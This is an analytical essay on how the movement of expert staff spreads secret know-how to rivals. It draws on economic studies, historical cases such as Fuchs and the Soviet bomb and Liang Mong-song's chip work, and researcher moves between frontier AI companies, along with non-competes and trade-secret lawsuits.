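Two recent studies test whether companies do better after hiring AI experts. Baviskar and colleagues (see the first section) identified about 2,000 leading AI scientists, roughly the top 0.2% by citation record in each of ten subfields, and linked about 22,000 of their US-based students and postdocs to employers. They then compared publicly traded companies over time, controlling for characteristics of each company that didn't change.

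A company with 10% more of these graduates produced roughly 0.6% to 1.3% more value from the same capital and labour. Such comparisons can be very misleading if they don't account for capital and employment. Before the researchers did so, their estimate was more than two and a half times as high, because growing companies hire more of everyone.

Even the adjusted estimate may not be an effect of hiring. The researchers warn that firms expecting to become more productive may recruit elite graduates in advance, and that they can't observe changes in management quality. They also cite earlier work that found no significant productivity gain from hiring AI workers in general. Perhaps only workers with elite training raise productivity, or perhaps elite graduates choose companies that would have improved without them.

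Wang, Feng and Sun (2025), in *AI Spillover is Different*, studied a much broader group of about 1.2 million AI workers. They identified these workers by searching for keywords in the job titles and descriptions of about 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023. They then traced the workers' moves from nearly 16,000 employers into 2,189 public American companies.

Their main measure is the AI intensity of the companies a firm hires from. Suppose a firm gets 60% of its AI recruits from a company where AI workers are 1% of staff, and 40% from one where they are 3%. The measure is then 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 3% = 1.8%. If recruits bring their old employers' AI knowledge with them, firms with a higher value should sell more with the same inputs.

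They did, but only slightly. A 10% higher value was associated with about 0.05% more sales. The paper describes AI spillovers as two to three times larger than those from ordinary information technology (IT), but this is relative to the number of workers. The AI estimate is about a sixth to a quarter of the IT estimates, and there are about a tenth as many AI workers as IT workers.

Wang and colleagues compared firms within the same industry but did not control for each firm's permanent characteristics, because firms tend to keep hiring from the same places. A well-run firm that has always hired from AI-intensive companies would therefore appear to have benefited from those hires. To reduce this problem, the researchers used differences in how strictly states enforce non-compete agreements to predict where firms could hire. The new estimates had the same direction as the originals but were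 so much larger that the researchers relied only on the direction.

The paper's best-known conclusion is that the gains come from hiring from "flat" organisations, which have few layers of management, and from companies that run many quick experiments. The first part is doubtful because the paper measures flatness by dividing a company's number of employees by its number of management levels, which cannot exceed 12. A company with 60,000 employees and 12 levels scores 5,000, while a start-up with 50 employees and 5 levels scores 10. The measure may largely reflect size, in which case the finding could just mean that recruits from large companies are worth more.

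Both studies use the wrong outcome and the wrong timescale for judging how mobility affects frontier leads. Sales and productivity are only loosely related to the capability of a developer's best model, and most of the companies involved don't build frontier models. Baviskar and colleagues use yearly accounts, and Wang and colleagues count any move within the past five years. Such data could easily miss the effect of a hire that saved a follower two months on one important method. Neither study includes privately held start-ups among the hiring companies, although many of the moves that matter most for frontier leads have been to such firms.

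### What moving to industry does to publication

Movement can also reduce how much knowledge reaches everyone else. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked publication records to American employment data for 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019, but industry's share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%.

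To estimate the effect of moving to industry, the researchers compared academics who made that move with academics who moved to another university. Everyone in the comparison had chosen to change jobs, which removes the selection bias that comes from comparing people who move with people who stay. The researchers also matched people by field, age and year. They studied moves between 2004 and 2018 and tracked each person's output for three years before and after the move.

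Three years after the move, those who had gone to industry were writing about 65% fewer papers than they otherwise would have, judging by the comparison group. They also produced over six times as many patents, although the probability of patenting in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points. The two groups had been on similar paths before the move, so it is hard to attribute the change to researchers already losing interest in publishing.

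People who choose industry may still differ from those who stay in academia. Some probably leave because they want to build products, and would have published less in any job. The moves also predate the recent competition over large language models, and the effect could be larger now that companies have more to hide. The study does not cover moves between companies, where researchers may already publish little.

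About 70% of the academics who left for industry were still there five years later. The companies that hire them gain their labour and knowledge, while rivals and universities have less published research to learn from. In the earlier example, a follower's diffusion rate of 1 consisted of about 0.56 from departures and 0.44 from papers, released models and copied outputs. If less publishing cut the 0.44 to 0.3, the follower's lag would grow from 6 months to 7, and the share of diffusion that depends on hiring the leader's staff would rise from 56% to 65%.

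## Historical cases of experts carrying a secret technology to a rival

Patent and employment studies show that people carry knowledge to new employers, but not how many months this takes off a leader's lead. Histories of single technologies are better evidence of that, because they record when the leader and the follower each succeeded and what passed between them. But they are a biased sample, because historians mostly write about experts who seem to have changed the outcome.

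### Copying a laser

In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a small but powerful gas laser that it had kept classified since first operating it in 1968. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) traced how the skill to build it reached Britain. He found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to, and interviewed staff there and at five North American laboratories.

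Nobody Collins spoke to had got the laser working from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all been in contact with one that already had a working laser. In four of the twelve links he traced, someone had worked for a time at the other laboratory. The rest relied on visits and phone calls, so personal contact seems to have been necessary but a change of employer was not. The contact also had to be with someone who had built the laser. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from a person who had all the details but had never built one, and both failed.

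Written instructions left out things that nobody had thought to mention. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a laser's large, heavy capacitor. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally put it on the bench, but then the wire to the top electrode would be too long for the laser to work. Someone who had visited another laboratory would know to build a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

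The experts did not fully understand the laser either. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British group found impossible. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape and an American group used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation between the British groups could have saved perhaps six months on this one component.

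Some of the gaps in the papers were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always showed that its authors had achieved a result but never gave enough detail for anyone else to repeat it.

The study is small, and Collins admits that a new experimental field probably suited his argument unusually well. He also accepts that a laboratory could reinvent the laser. A British government laboratory and a French one were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version. Elsewhere, delays were much longer. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes part of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

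### Klaus Fuchs and the Soviet bomb

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own just over four years later, on 29 August 1949. By then, it had received detailed reports from Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team working on the American project. Fuchs worked in New York on gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium, and then at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from August 1944 to June 1946.

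The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi examined this case in a 1995 essay on tacit knowledge in weapons design, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). Fuchs supplied a diagram and description of the plutonium bomb, and the Soviet designers decided to copy it. But neither he nor anyone else from the American project joined the Soviet one. The case is therefore evidence of what a rival can do with documents but without the people who wrote them.

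Estimates of the time Fuchs saved the Soviet Union are fairly close together. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission put it at one to two years in a November 1950 newspaper report, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, estimated that Fuchs and three other scientists and technicians together saved at least 18 months. Georgy Flerov, a physicist on the Soviet project, thought that spies had saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years. The agreement makes these estimates more credible, because American officials had some reason to stress the damage and Soviet physicists had some reason to stress their own achievement.

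But none of these figures comes with a detailed calculation. The committee reasoned that the American project would have been at least 18 months further ahead if it had known early in the war what the Soviet Union knew by the end of 1945. That figure measures how much work the information replaced, but the date of the Soviet test depended on the slowest part of the project, which was probably not the design of the bomb.

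The historian Michael Gordin argues in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the shortage of uranium and the state of Soviet heavy industry caused most of the delay. An American-led trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. In a 2018 Nuclear Museum interview, the historian David Holloway says that more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb project in some way by 1951, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. In 1945 a Soviet team found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, said this saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. The find may have saved about as much time as the lower estimates of what Fuchs's information saved.

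Some of what Fuchs revealed also came too early to matter. Soviet plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951, so his reports on gaseous diffusion could have done little to speed up the 1949 test, which used plutonium.

Fuchs's most useful information was probably about what would not work. In the simplest kind of atomic bomb, a gun fires one piece of nuclear material into another. Los Alamos had planned a plutonium version but abandoned it in 1944, after finding that plutonium from reactors emits too many stray neutrons. Soviet physicists had no plutonium to test, and learned of the problem from Fuchs. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that his information also gave Soviet physicists the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

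Soviet scientists still had to do most of the work. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the bomb, said that his team repeated all the calculations and experiments. One reason was that Kurchatov had to keep the source of his information secret from most of his colleagues. The secret police chief in charge had also suspected early on that the reports were a trap. A follower with only a stolen document has no one to ask about it, so it has to spend time checking the contents.

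The Soviet Union could check the intelligence because it already had excellent physicists. By 1941, Khariton and a colleague had calculated that a uranium bomb would need only about 10 kilograms of material. Holloway thinks the Soviet project could have gone ahead without the intelligence, though more slowly.

Comparing the test date with American forecasts would give a much larger figure for the time saved. In September 1948 the CIA thought the first Soviet test would most probably come in mid-1953, nearly four years later than it did. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, told the Senate in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy. Gordin found that people with more access to American secrets tended to give longer estimates, and that the shorter estimates were more accurate. Groves knew how hard the industrial work had been,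 but he overestimated the American lead because he did not expect Stalin to put that work ahead of the needs of an impoverished population.

### Britain's bomb

Unlike the Soviet Union, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. The US Atomic Energy Act ended cooperation in 1946, and the British had agreed to leave their written records behind, so they wrote a manual from memory. Fuchs contributed more than most because he remembered the work well and had secretly taken documents. He helped both Britain and the Soviet Union copy the same bomb.

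Britain began its project in 1947 and tested a bomb in October 1952, taking longer than the Americans took to build the original or the Soviets took to copy it. The British veterans of the Manhattan Project could list the bomb's parts and explain its principle, but they often didn't know how to make the parts. Nobody on the team knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not damage. The team could not stop the shaped explosive charges from shrinking unevenly as they set, so it filled the gaps with PVC tape. It also had to repeat experiments because the numerical results were still in America.

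The team also changed the design. The British thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon, and wanted the crew to finish assembling it in flight. In-flight assembly raised the risk of an accidental nuclear reaction, so the designers altered the core and had to recalculate how it would behave.

Part of the difficulty was that Los Alamos had grown to about 3,000 technical staff. Twenty or so people could not know everything an organisation of that size had learned, even if they had worked in many of its divisions.

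The dates do not show that Fuchs's papers were worth more than twenty experienced scientists, because the two projects also differed in funding and government support. Stalin gave his project top priority and told Kurchatov to spare no expense. Britain had less money for producing plutonium, and other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff. MacKenzie and Spinardi do not estimate how much time the returning scientists saved, and it cannot be calculated from the dates alone.

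### Does building a bomb depend on tacit knowledge?

MacKenzie and Spinardi used these histories to argue that nuclear weapons design depends on know-how that nobody has fully written down. They also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers told them that a newcomer with relevant training needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be properly trained. One designer had tried and failed to put the knowledge into a classified textbook.

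The second American weapons laboratory, Livermore, had access to Los Alamos's written information but few staff who had designed a bomb. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed badly. Livermore had deliberately chosen an untried design, however, which weakens the failures as evidence that written information is not enough without experienced designers. Pakistan reportedly received a complete Chinese design that had worked in a test, but still took several years to master a central part of it.

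Iraq started its nuclear programme in the mid-1970s, bought many of the specialised machines it needed and searched the published research thoroughly, but it still had no bomb by 1991. Israel had bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, but inspectors also identified a lack of skilled staff as a major weakness.

However, several countries built bombs without hiring anyone who had designed one before. The table gives dates from MacKenzie and Spinardi's essay.

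| Country | Project began | First test | Approximate duration | Contact with earlier designers | Tried to copy a design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 years | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 years | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 years | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 years | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 years | No | No |

These followers' first tests all seem to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that each country had to reinvent much of the technology, and took longer than the Americans did, although it knew from the start that a bomb was possible. But they acknowledge that these durations include the time each country needed to produce plutonium or enriched uranium. The durations also depend on money and urgency. Some of the designers they interviewed also had a motive to stress personal judgement, because its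 importance was an argument against banning nuclear tests.

The move from atomic to hydrogen bombs fits their argument less well, because three of the four countries that followed the United States made that move faster than it had. On balance, the need for tacit knowledge seems to have made a first bomb slower and more expensive for followers to build, but a determined state could re-create that knowledge. If so, experienced people would save a follower time but would not be indispensable.

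### Qian Xuesen and China's missiles

Qian Xuesen's case tests mobility more directly than Fuchs's because Qian himself moved to China. He had come to the United States as a student in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and questioned German rocket engineers for the US military in 1945. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance over alleged communist ties. It then prevented him from leaving the country for five years before deporting him in 1955. By then he had long been cut off from secret work.

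China put Qian Xuesen in charge of its new missile research academy in 1956. He knew the theory of flight and propulsion, had seen how a large American laboratory organised its research, and could train younger engineers. But China also needed factories, test sites and a missile to study. The Soviet Union delivered R-2 ballistic missiles, along with technical documents and advisers. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount that it promised China a prototype atomic bomb in a 1957 agreement but broke the promise.

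The advisers left in 1960, and China launched its own copy of the R-2 that November. Its first attempt at a more independent design, the Dongfeng-2, crashed in 1962. A corrected version flew successfully in 1964, and in 1966 a missile of this type carried a nuclear warhead to its target.

It is hard to believe the popular claim in China that Qian's return brought the country's missiles and atomic bomb forward by at least twenty years. Without him, China would still have had the Soviet missiles, engineers trained by Soviet specialists, and a government determined to succeed. China built its atomic bomb in about nine years without anyone who had designed one abroad, and the Dongfeng-2 missile flew eight years after the missile academy opened. These were different tasks, but the comparison gives no sign of a twenty-year advantage. Qian may have mattered most as an organiser and teacher, and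 the time saved by that kind of help is especially hard to estimate.

### Liang Mong-song and advanced chips

Chip manufacturing resembles frontier AI more closely, because a few companies compete for the same customers and experts can move between them. Liang Mong-song helped develop several generations of manufacturing process at TSMC, the leading Taiwanese chipmaker. He left in 2009, taught in South Korea and formally joined Samsung in 2011.

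At that time Samsung was making 32-nanometre chips and TSMC was starting on 28. In early 2015 Samsung began mass production of 14-nanometre chips, roughly half a year before TSMC's comparable 16-nanometre process. Samsung had therefore gone from following TSMC to leading it about four years after hiring one of TSMC's senior researchers.

TSMC sued Liang in Taiwan. An appeal court ruled in its favour in 2014, and the Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2015. The ruling barred him from disclosing TSMC's secrets and from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. By then Samsung's new process was already in production, so the order came too late to protect TSMC's lead in that generation.

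How much of the gain came from Liang is uncertain. Samsung was spending billions of dollars on its factories and belonged to a research alliance with IBM. TSMC had also put effort into an intermediate 20-nanometre process before moving to 16. The court ruled on what Liang could do and disclose, and did not establish how long Samsung would have taken without him.

In 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which was having trouble with its 28-nanometre process. SMIC started volume production at 14 nanometres in late 2019, more than four years after Samsung and TSMC. By 2022 it was making 7-nanometre chips, about four years after TSMC. In a December 2020 resignation letter, Liang, who ended up staying, wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had done in three years what would take an ordinary company ten or more. That would have saved at least seven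 years, but this is his own estimate, made during a dispute with the board, and he credited the whole team.

SMIC's case also shows the limits of expertise. Liang brought experience of several process generations, but export restrictions kept SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. TSMC used these machines for its latest generations. SMIC's engineers found a way to make 7-nanometre chips with older machines, but this took more steps and cost more.

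### How AI differs

A developer copying a frontier model does not need to mine uranium or build reactors. Its methods are mostly software, and copied code behaves much more predictably than a laser rebuilt from a diagram. Far more of the basic knowledge is also public than it was for the bomb. Written sources should therefore be more useful in AI than they were in Collins's study, and an experienced recruit should save less time.

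AI also moves faster, so savings in years don't carry over directly. The Soviet test came about four years after the American one. If Fuchs saved one to two years, the lag would otherwise have been about five to six years, so his reports cut it by between a fifth and a third. For an AI lag that ended up at six months, the same proportions would mean a saving of 1.5 to 3 months from an original lag of 7.5 to 9 months. This only gives a sense of scale, since the proportions may differ for AI, and Fuchs sent documents, whereas an AI company would hire the person.

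Advanced chips are AI's nearest equivalent of uranium. A recruit can't replace missing chips, but one who knows how to avoid failed experiments can help a rival get more from a limited supply, much as Fuchs's reports let Soviet scientists concentrate on fewer designs.

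## Researchers moving between the leading AI companies

Frontier AI companies offer a more direct test of how mobility affects a lead than bombs or lasers do, because researchers often move between these companies and independent firms score their models soon after release. The test is still rough, because the companies that hired most aggressively were also buying huge numbers of chips, which may have improved their models as much as the new researchers did.

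### From founding exits to a hiring market

The most important early departures led to new companies. In 2021 a group from OpenAI, including people who had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic. In 2023 two researchers who had worked on Meta's first Llama model helped found Mistral in Paris, and Elon Musk announced xAI with eleven co-founders, many of them from Google, DeepMind and OpenAI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, left the same year and launched Thinking Machines in early 2025.

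Meta spent heavily to catch up after its Llama 4 models disappointed users in April 2025. That June, according to Fortune (2026), it paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Wang and Mark Zuckerberg recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Apple for a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. They also hired Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines. Meta's offers reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and in some cases billions (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*).

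Thinking Machines lost more people in January 2026, when co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz and an early colleague, Sam Schoenholz, went back to OpenAI. Axios later relayed a report that Lilian Weng was rejoining OpenAI too, making her the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Moves like these lengthen a lead, because OpenAI gained the researchers' labour and whatever they had learned elsewhere, while a possible rival became weaker. A former OpenAI researcher suggested to Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI had seen a chance to hurt the start-up's fundraising.

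Google DeepMind had the most prominent losses of 2026, described in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). In June Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. He had been back at Google for only two years, after it reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to rehire him through a deal with his start-up, Character.AI. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic, and two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed him. In August Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and three senior colleagues left to found a start-up called Discovery Loop.

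Google's weaker position was partly a cause of these exits as well as a result of them. Current and former staff told Nolan that people were leaving partly because they were frustrated with where Google stood in the race. They also mentioned low morale, cash offers, and the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public.

DeepMind's attempts to protect its knowledge may also have contributed to researchers leaving. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab was delaying some strategically sensitive papers by six months. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, thinks the stricter rules made DeepMind less attractive to people who wanted to publish. The evidence is mainly that the rules and the departures came at about the same time. If Zeki is right, the rules made rivals wait longer for DeepMind's papers but also made it easier for them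 to hire the people who wrote them.

### How many researchers leave

Public lists of moves are useful for finding press reports but not for measuring how often people move. Three reports from Keenable, a service that compiles reports automatically from web sources, give very different counts. *The talent war runs one way* lists 14 moves from January 2025 to 27 August 2026. The other two answer almost the same question and both stop at 2 September 2026, yet *Google DeepMind is the biggest donor in the frontier talent shuffle* lists 36 moves and *57 researchers changed frontier labs since 2025* lists 57. The gap between these two is probably partly because the longer list covers thirteen companies rather than eight, and because the service was told to be extremely thorough when compiling it. All three reports depend on journalists noticing a move, so they mostly capture famous people. The longest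 list also counts one researcher twice because he reportedly went from xAI to Meta and from Meta to OpenAI within a month, which would have given Meta little time to learn from him.

Broader figures come from SignalFire (2025) and Zeki, two firms that analyse career data. Both benefit from publicity for striking results. SignalFire is a venture capital firm, and its report advertises Beacon, its system for tracking 650 million professionals. Zeki gave its figures exclusively to Fortune.

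| Company | Recent hires retained over two years (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 in mid-2026 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 in 2025 |
| Meta | 64% | 3 in 2025 |

The number of hires per departure is a poor measure of how many people leave. Suppose two companies each have 1,000 staff and lose 100 a year. If one hires 200 people and the other 2,000, their ratios are 2 and 20, although both lost the same share of staff. Anthropic's ratio is high partly because it was growing fast. Estimates of the ratio also differ widely. OODA Loop reports that SignalFire put Anthropic at 2.68 hires per departure in 2025, about an eighth of Zeki's figure. Zeki counts only research and advanced-engineering staff, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

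SignalFire's retention figures are closer to the input the waiting-time formula requires. However, Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautions that retention at Anthropic and OpenAI is hard to assess because both companies have short histories and small staffs. If 78% of DeepMind's recruits are still there two years after joining, about 12% leave each year. Zeki found that 60% of recent DeepMind leavers went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. Together, these figures imply that about 7% of staff leave for those three rivals each year, roughly half the 15% in the earlier example. If 50 people know a secret and 30% of leavers can re-create it, the secret then takes an average of 11 months to get out, instead of 5. For OpenAI, with 67% retention and the same share of leavers going to rivals, the average is about 7 months. These estimates are rough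 because the retention figures predate Meta's hiring drive and DeepMind's losses of 2026.

The direction of movement is clearer. Fortune (2025) reported SignalFire's finding that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost eleven to one. In Zeki's later data, 25% of people leaving DeepMind went to Anthropic, making it their most common destination. Because Anthropic was one of the leaders by 2026, much of this movement carried knowledge towards the front of the field.

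DeepMind probably did not lose headcount in language models and multimodal systems, although Zeki reported a net loss of these specialists. Zeki concluded this because they were 19.2% of the people who left over twelve months and only 15.6% of those who joined. But those shares don't account for DeepMind hiring about two people for each one who left. For every 100 leavers, it lost about 19 such specialists and gained about 31. DeepMind may still have lost experience, since a new recruit is less experienced than the co-leader of Gemini.

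### What xAI got from its founders and its chips

xAI started with experienced people and no existing organisation. It released its first model, Grok-1, in November 2023, four months after it announced itself. By xAI's own account the model beat GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had made public a year earlier, but was weaker than GPT-4, which had been out for eight months. The founders' knowledge had thus produced a respectable model quickly without bringing xAI level with the leaders.

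xAI then built a data centre in Memphis called Colossus, which began running with about 100,000 Nvidia chips in September 2024 and soon had twice as many. Grok 3, trained there, came out in February 2025 and was competitive with the best models of the time. That July, two years after xAI's launch, Grok 4 took first place on the main index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Most of xAI's founders had been there from the beginning, but the company reached the front only after it had the chips, which suggests that a lack of computing power had been holding it back.

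Meta's experience suggests that chips were not enough either. In October 2024, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta was training Llama 4 on a cluster of more than 100,000 chips, about as many as xAI had at the time, but Llama 4 did badly. The comparison is imperfect because the companies may have divided their chips between projects differently, but it is hard to explain Llama 4's weakness by a lack of hardware.

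Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, when the company became part of SpaceX. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) put xAI's Grok 4.5 at 54 points and the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, at 61. xAI was clearly behind, but it should have been much further behind if the departed founders' personal knowledge had still been essential. By then they had probably passed on much of what they knew, and xAI could hire others.

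### What Meta got from its hiring drive

Meta's new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026, ten months after the Scale AI deal. Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth, behind models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (*Muse Spark*, 2026). Meta acknowledged that it was still behind in coding and long autonomous tasks. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 61 points, the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026). OpenAI's model had been out since at least mid-July, so Meta reached that level at least six weeks later.

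Zuckerberg said in October that Meta had reached the frontier with two further models, Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. Independent scores are mixed. Chen (2026) reported in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* that Muse Wonder Full scored 56 points, 2 behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests and moved most of the index to private questions or answers, which developers cannot easily train for. Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the new version. Muse Wonder scored 44, according to *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). That 14-point gap may be partly because Muse Wonder is the weaker of the two Meta models and partly because the tests changed.

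Even the less flattering score is a large improvement on Meta's position after Llama 4. But besides hiring people, Meta planned to spend $145 billion on capital investment in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025, according to *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026). The Scale AI deal cost about a tenth of the 2026 figure. Meta trained the Muse Wonder models in Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, according to *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* (Fried, 2026). Nobody outside Meta can tell how well its old team would have done with this much computing power.

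Companies that did not join the bidding offer a partial comparison. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that four developers had come within single digits of first place since early June: Meta, xAI, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. The last two are Chinese, and Kahn and Goldman say that Chinese labs in general do not compete for the same pool of researchers. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57, three points more than Meta's model. On the new index in October, a later Moonshot model scored 46, slightly above Muse Wonder.

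Moonshot therefore stayed level with Meta without a hiring drive like Meta's, which counts against the idea that a follower must hire the leaders' staff to get this close to them. Moonshot had other ways to learn, including published research and the outputs of leading models, but Meta could use most of these too. Meta's hiring may still have been worth the money, because the company was rebuilding after a failure and might have done much worse with its old team.

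Meta also found it easier to attract researchers than to turn them into a lasting team. Axios reports that several of the prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, and Yann LeCun, who had founded its older research laboratory, announced the next month that he was leaving. Axios also points out that frequent departures disrupt the trust and long-term teamwork that research depends on. Cohen and Levinthal's argument about newcomers implies that a recruit may know how OpenAI trains a model but still has to learn whose approval to get at Meta, how Meta's software works and which of its data are good.

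It is difficult to say how much delay this caused. Ten months is not obviously slow for assembling a team, preparing data and training a new model. But anyone who joined from OpenAI in mid-2025 brought knowledge that was almost a year old when Muse Spark came out. If such knowledge loses value as quickly as Buck's estimate of 2.5 months suggests, the recruits' general skill and judgement must have mattered more to the finished model than any particular secret.

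Thinking Machines had former OpenAI leaders and raised about $2 billion in July 2025. By January 2026, it had released one product, a tool for adapting other developers' open models. Its founders had not turned their knowledge into a competing model, and some of them had left. Kahn and Goldman suggest that young companies like it may have had trouble getting enough chips, and a former OpenAI researcher told them that unclear product plans had frustrated staff. Half a year after a large fundraising is also early to judge a company, and Thinking Machines may not have been trying to match OpenAI's models by then.

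### What slows departures down

California, which has the most leading AI companies, has treated most non-compete agreements as void since 1872. Since 2024 it has also barred employers from trying to enforce them against people who signed in another state. Researchers in San Francisco can therefore leave one company and immediately join a rival, as long as they don't take trade secrets with them. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban non-competes nationwide, but a Texas court struck down the rule in 2024 and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. In Michigan, inventors became less likely to change employers once companies there could enforce non-competes, so California's ban probably speeds up the spread of knowledge between the leading AI companies.

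In Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, courts enforce non-compete agreements if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind held some staff who worked on Gemini to six-month non-competes and some senior researchers to terms of up to a year, and that it kept paying them during that time. The British government opened a consultation in November 2025 on limiting or banning non-competes.

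Paying departing researchers to wait before joining a rival works because their knowledge goes out of date. If a secret stays useful for a year on average, with a constant chance of losing its value, about 61% of what a researcher knows is still useful after six months and 37% after twelve. The new employer still gets an experienced researcher. DeepMind has to pay a salary to someone who does no work during the wait, and it can impose the wait only in places that allow it, so a colleague in the United States who knows the same secret can join a rival at once.

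Companies everywhere can pay people to stay. In August 2025, OpenAI gave many of its researchers and engineers special bonuses, some reportedly worth millions of dollars. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers. According to OODA Loop, he argued that this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. Raising everyone's pay would have been very expensive, and Pakes and Nitzan's contract has the same problem with large teams. Anthropic nevertheless had the best retention in SignalFire's data, so pay was probably not the main reason people stayed, although the young company's rapidly rising share value also gave them a reason to.

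Restricting access to projects limits what departing researchers can take with them. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had restricted access to sensitive algorithms and new products, and that while it was developing its reasoning model o1, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices. By Buck's account, OpenAI kept o1 secret for about ten months, so the restrictions may have helped. But other companies still released their own reasoning models soon after OpenAI showed that the approach worked.

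### Trade-secret cases

xAI tried to use the courts against people who left. In August 2025 it sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, and accused him of copying confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI.

xAI's case against OpenAI itself failed. The company sued in September 2025 and alleged that OpenAI had obtained source code and other secrets through several people it hired. Lin dismissed an early version in February 2026 and the whole suit on 15 June, with no chance for xAI to amend it again, as told in Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. An employer that hires a rival's engineer, and keeps no record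 of asking for secrets, is hard to sue successfully under that standard.

Apple makes a different argument in its suit against OpenAI, which now employs more than 400 former Apple employees. It alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates. If Apple can prove this, it will have evidence that the new employer sought the secrets, which xAI could not show. It would also mean that a company can learn from people it has only interviewed.

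The criminal case against Linwei Ding involved far more copied documents. Ding, a Google software engineer, uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. They covered Google's AI chips and the software that links thousands of chips into one supercomputer, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). While still at Google, he founded Zhisuan, a company in China that planned to copy and improve Google's computing platform.

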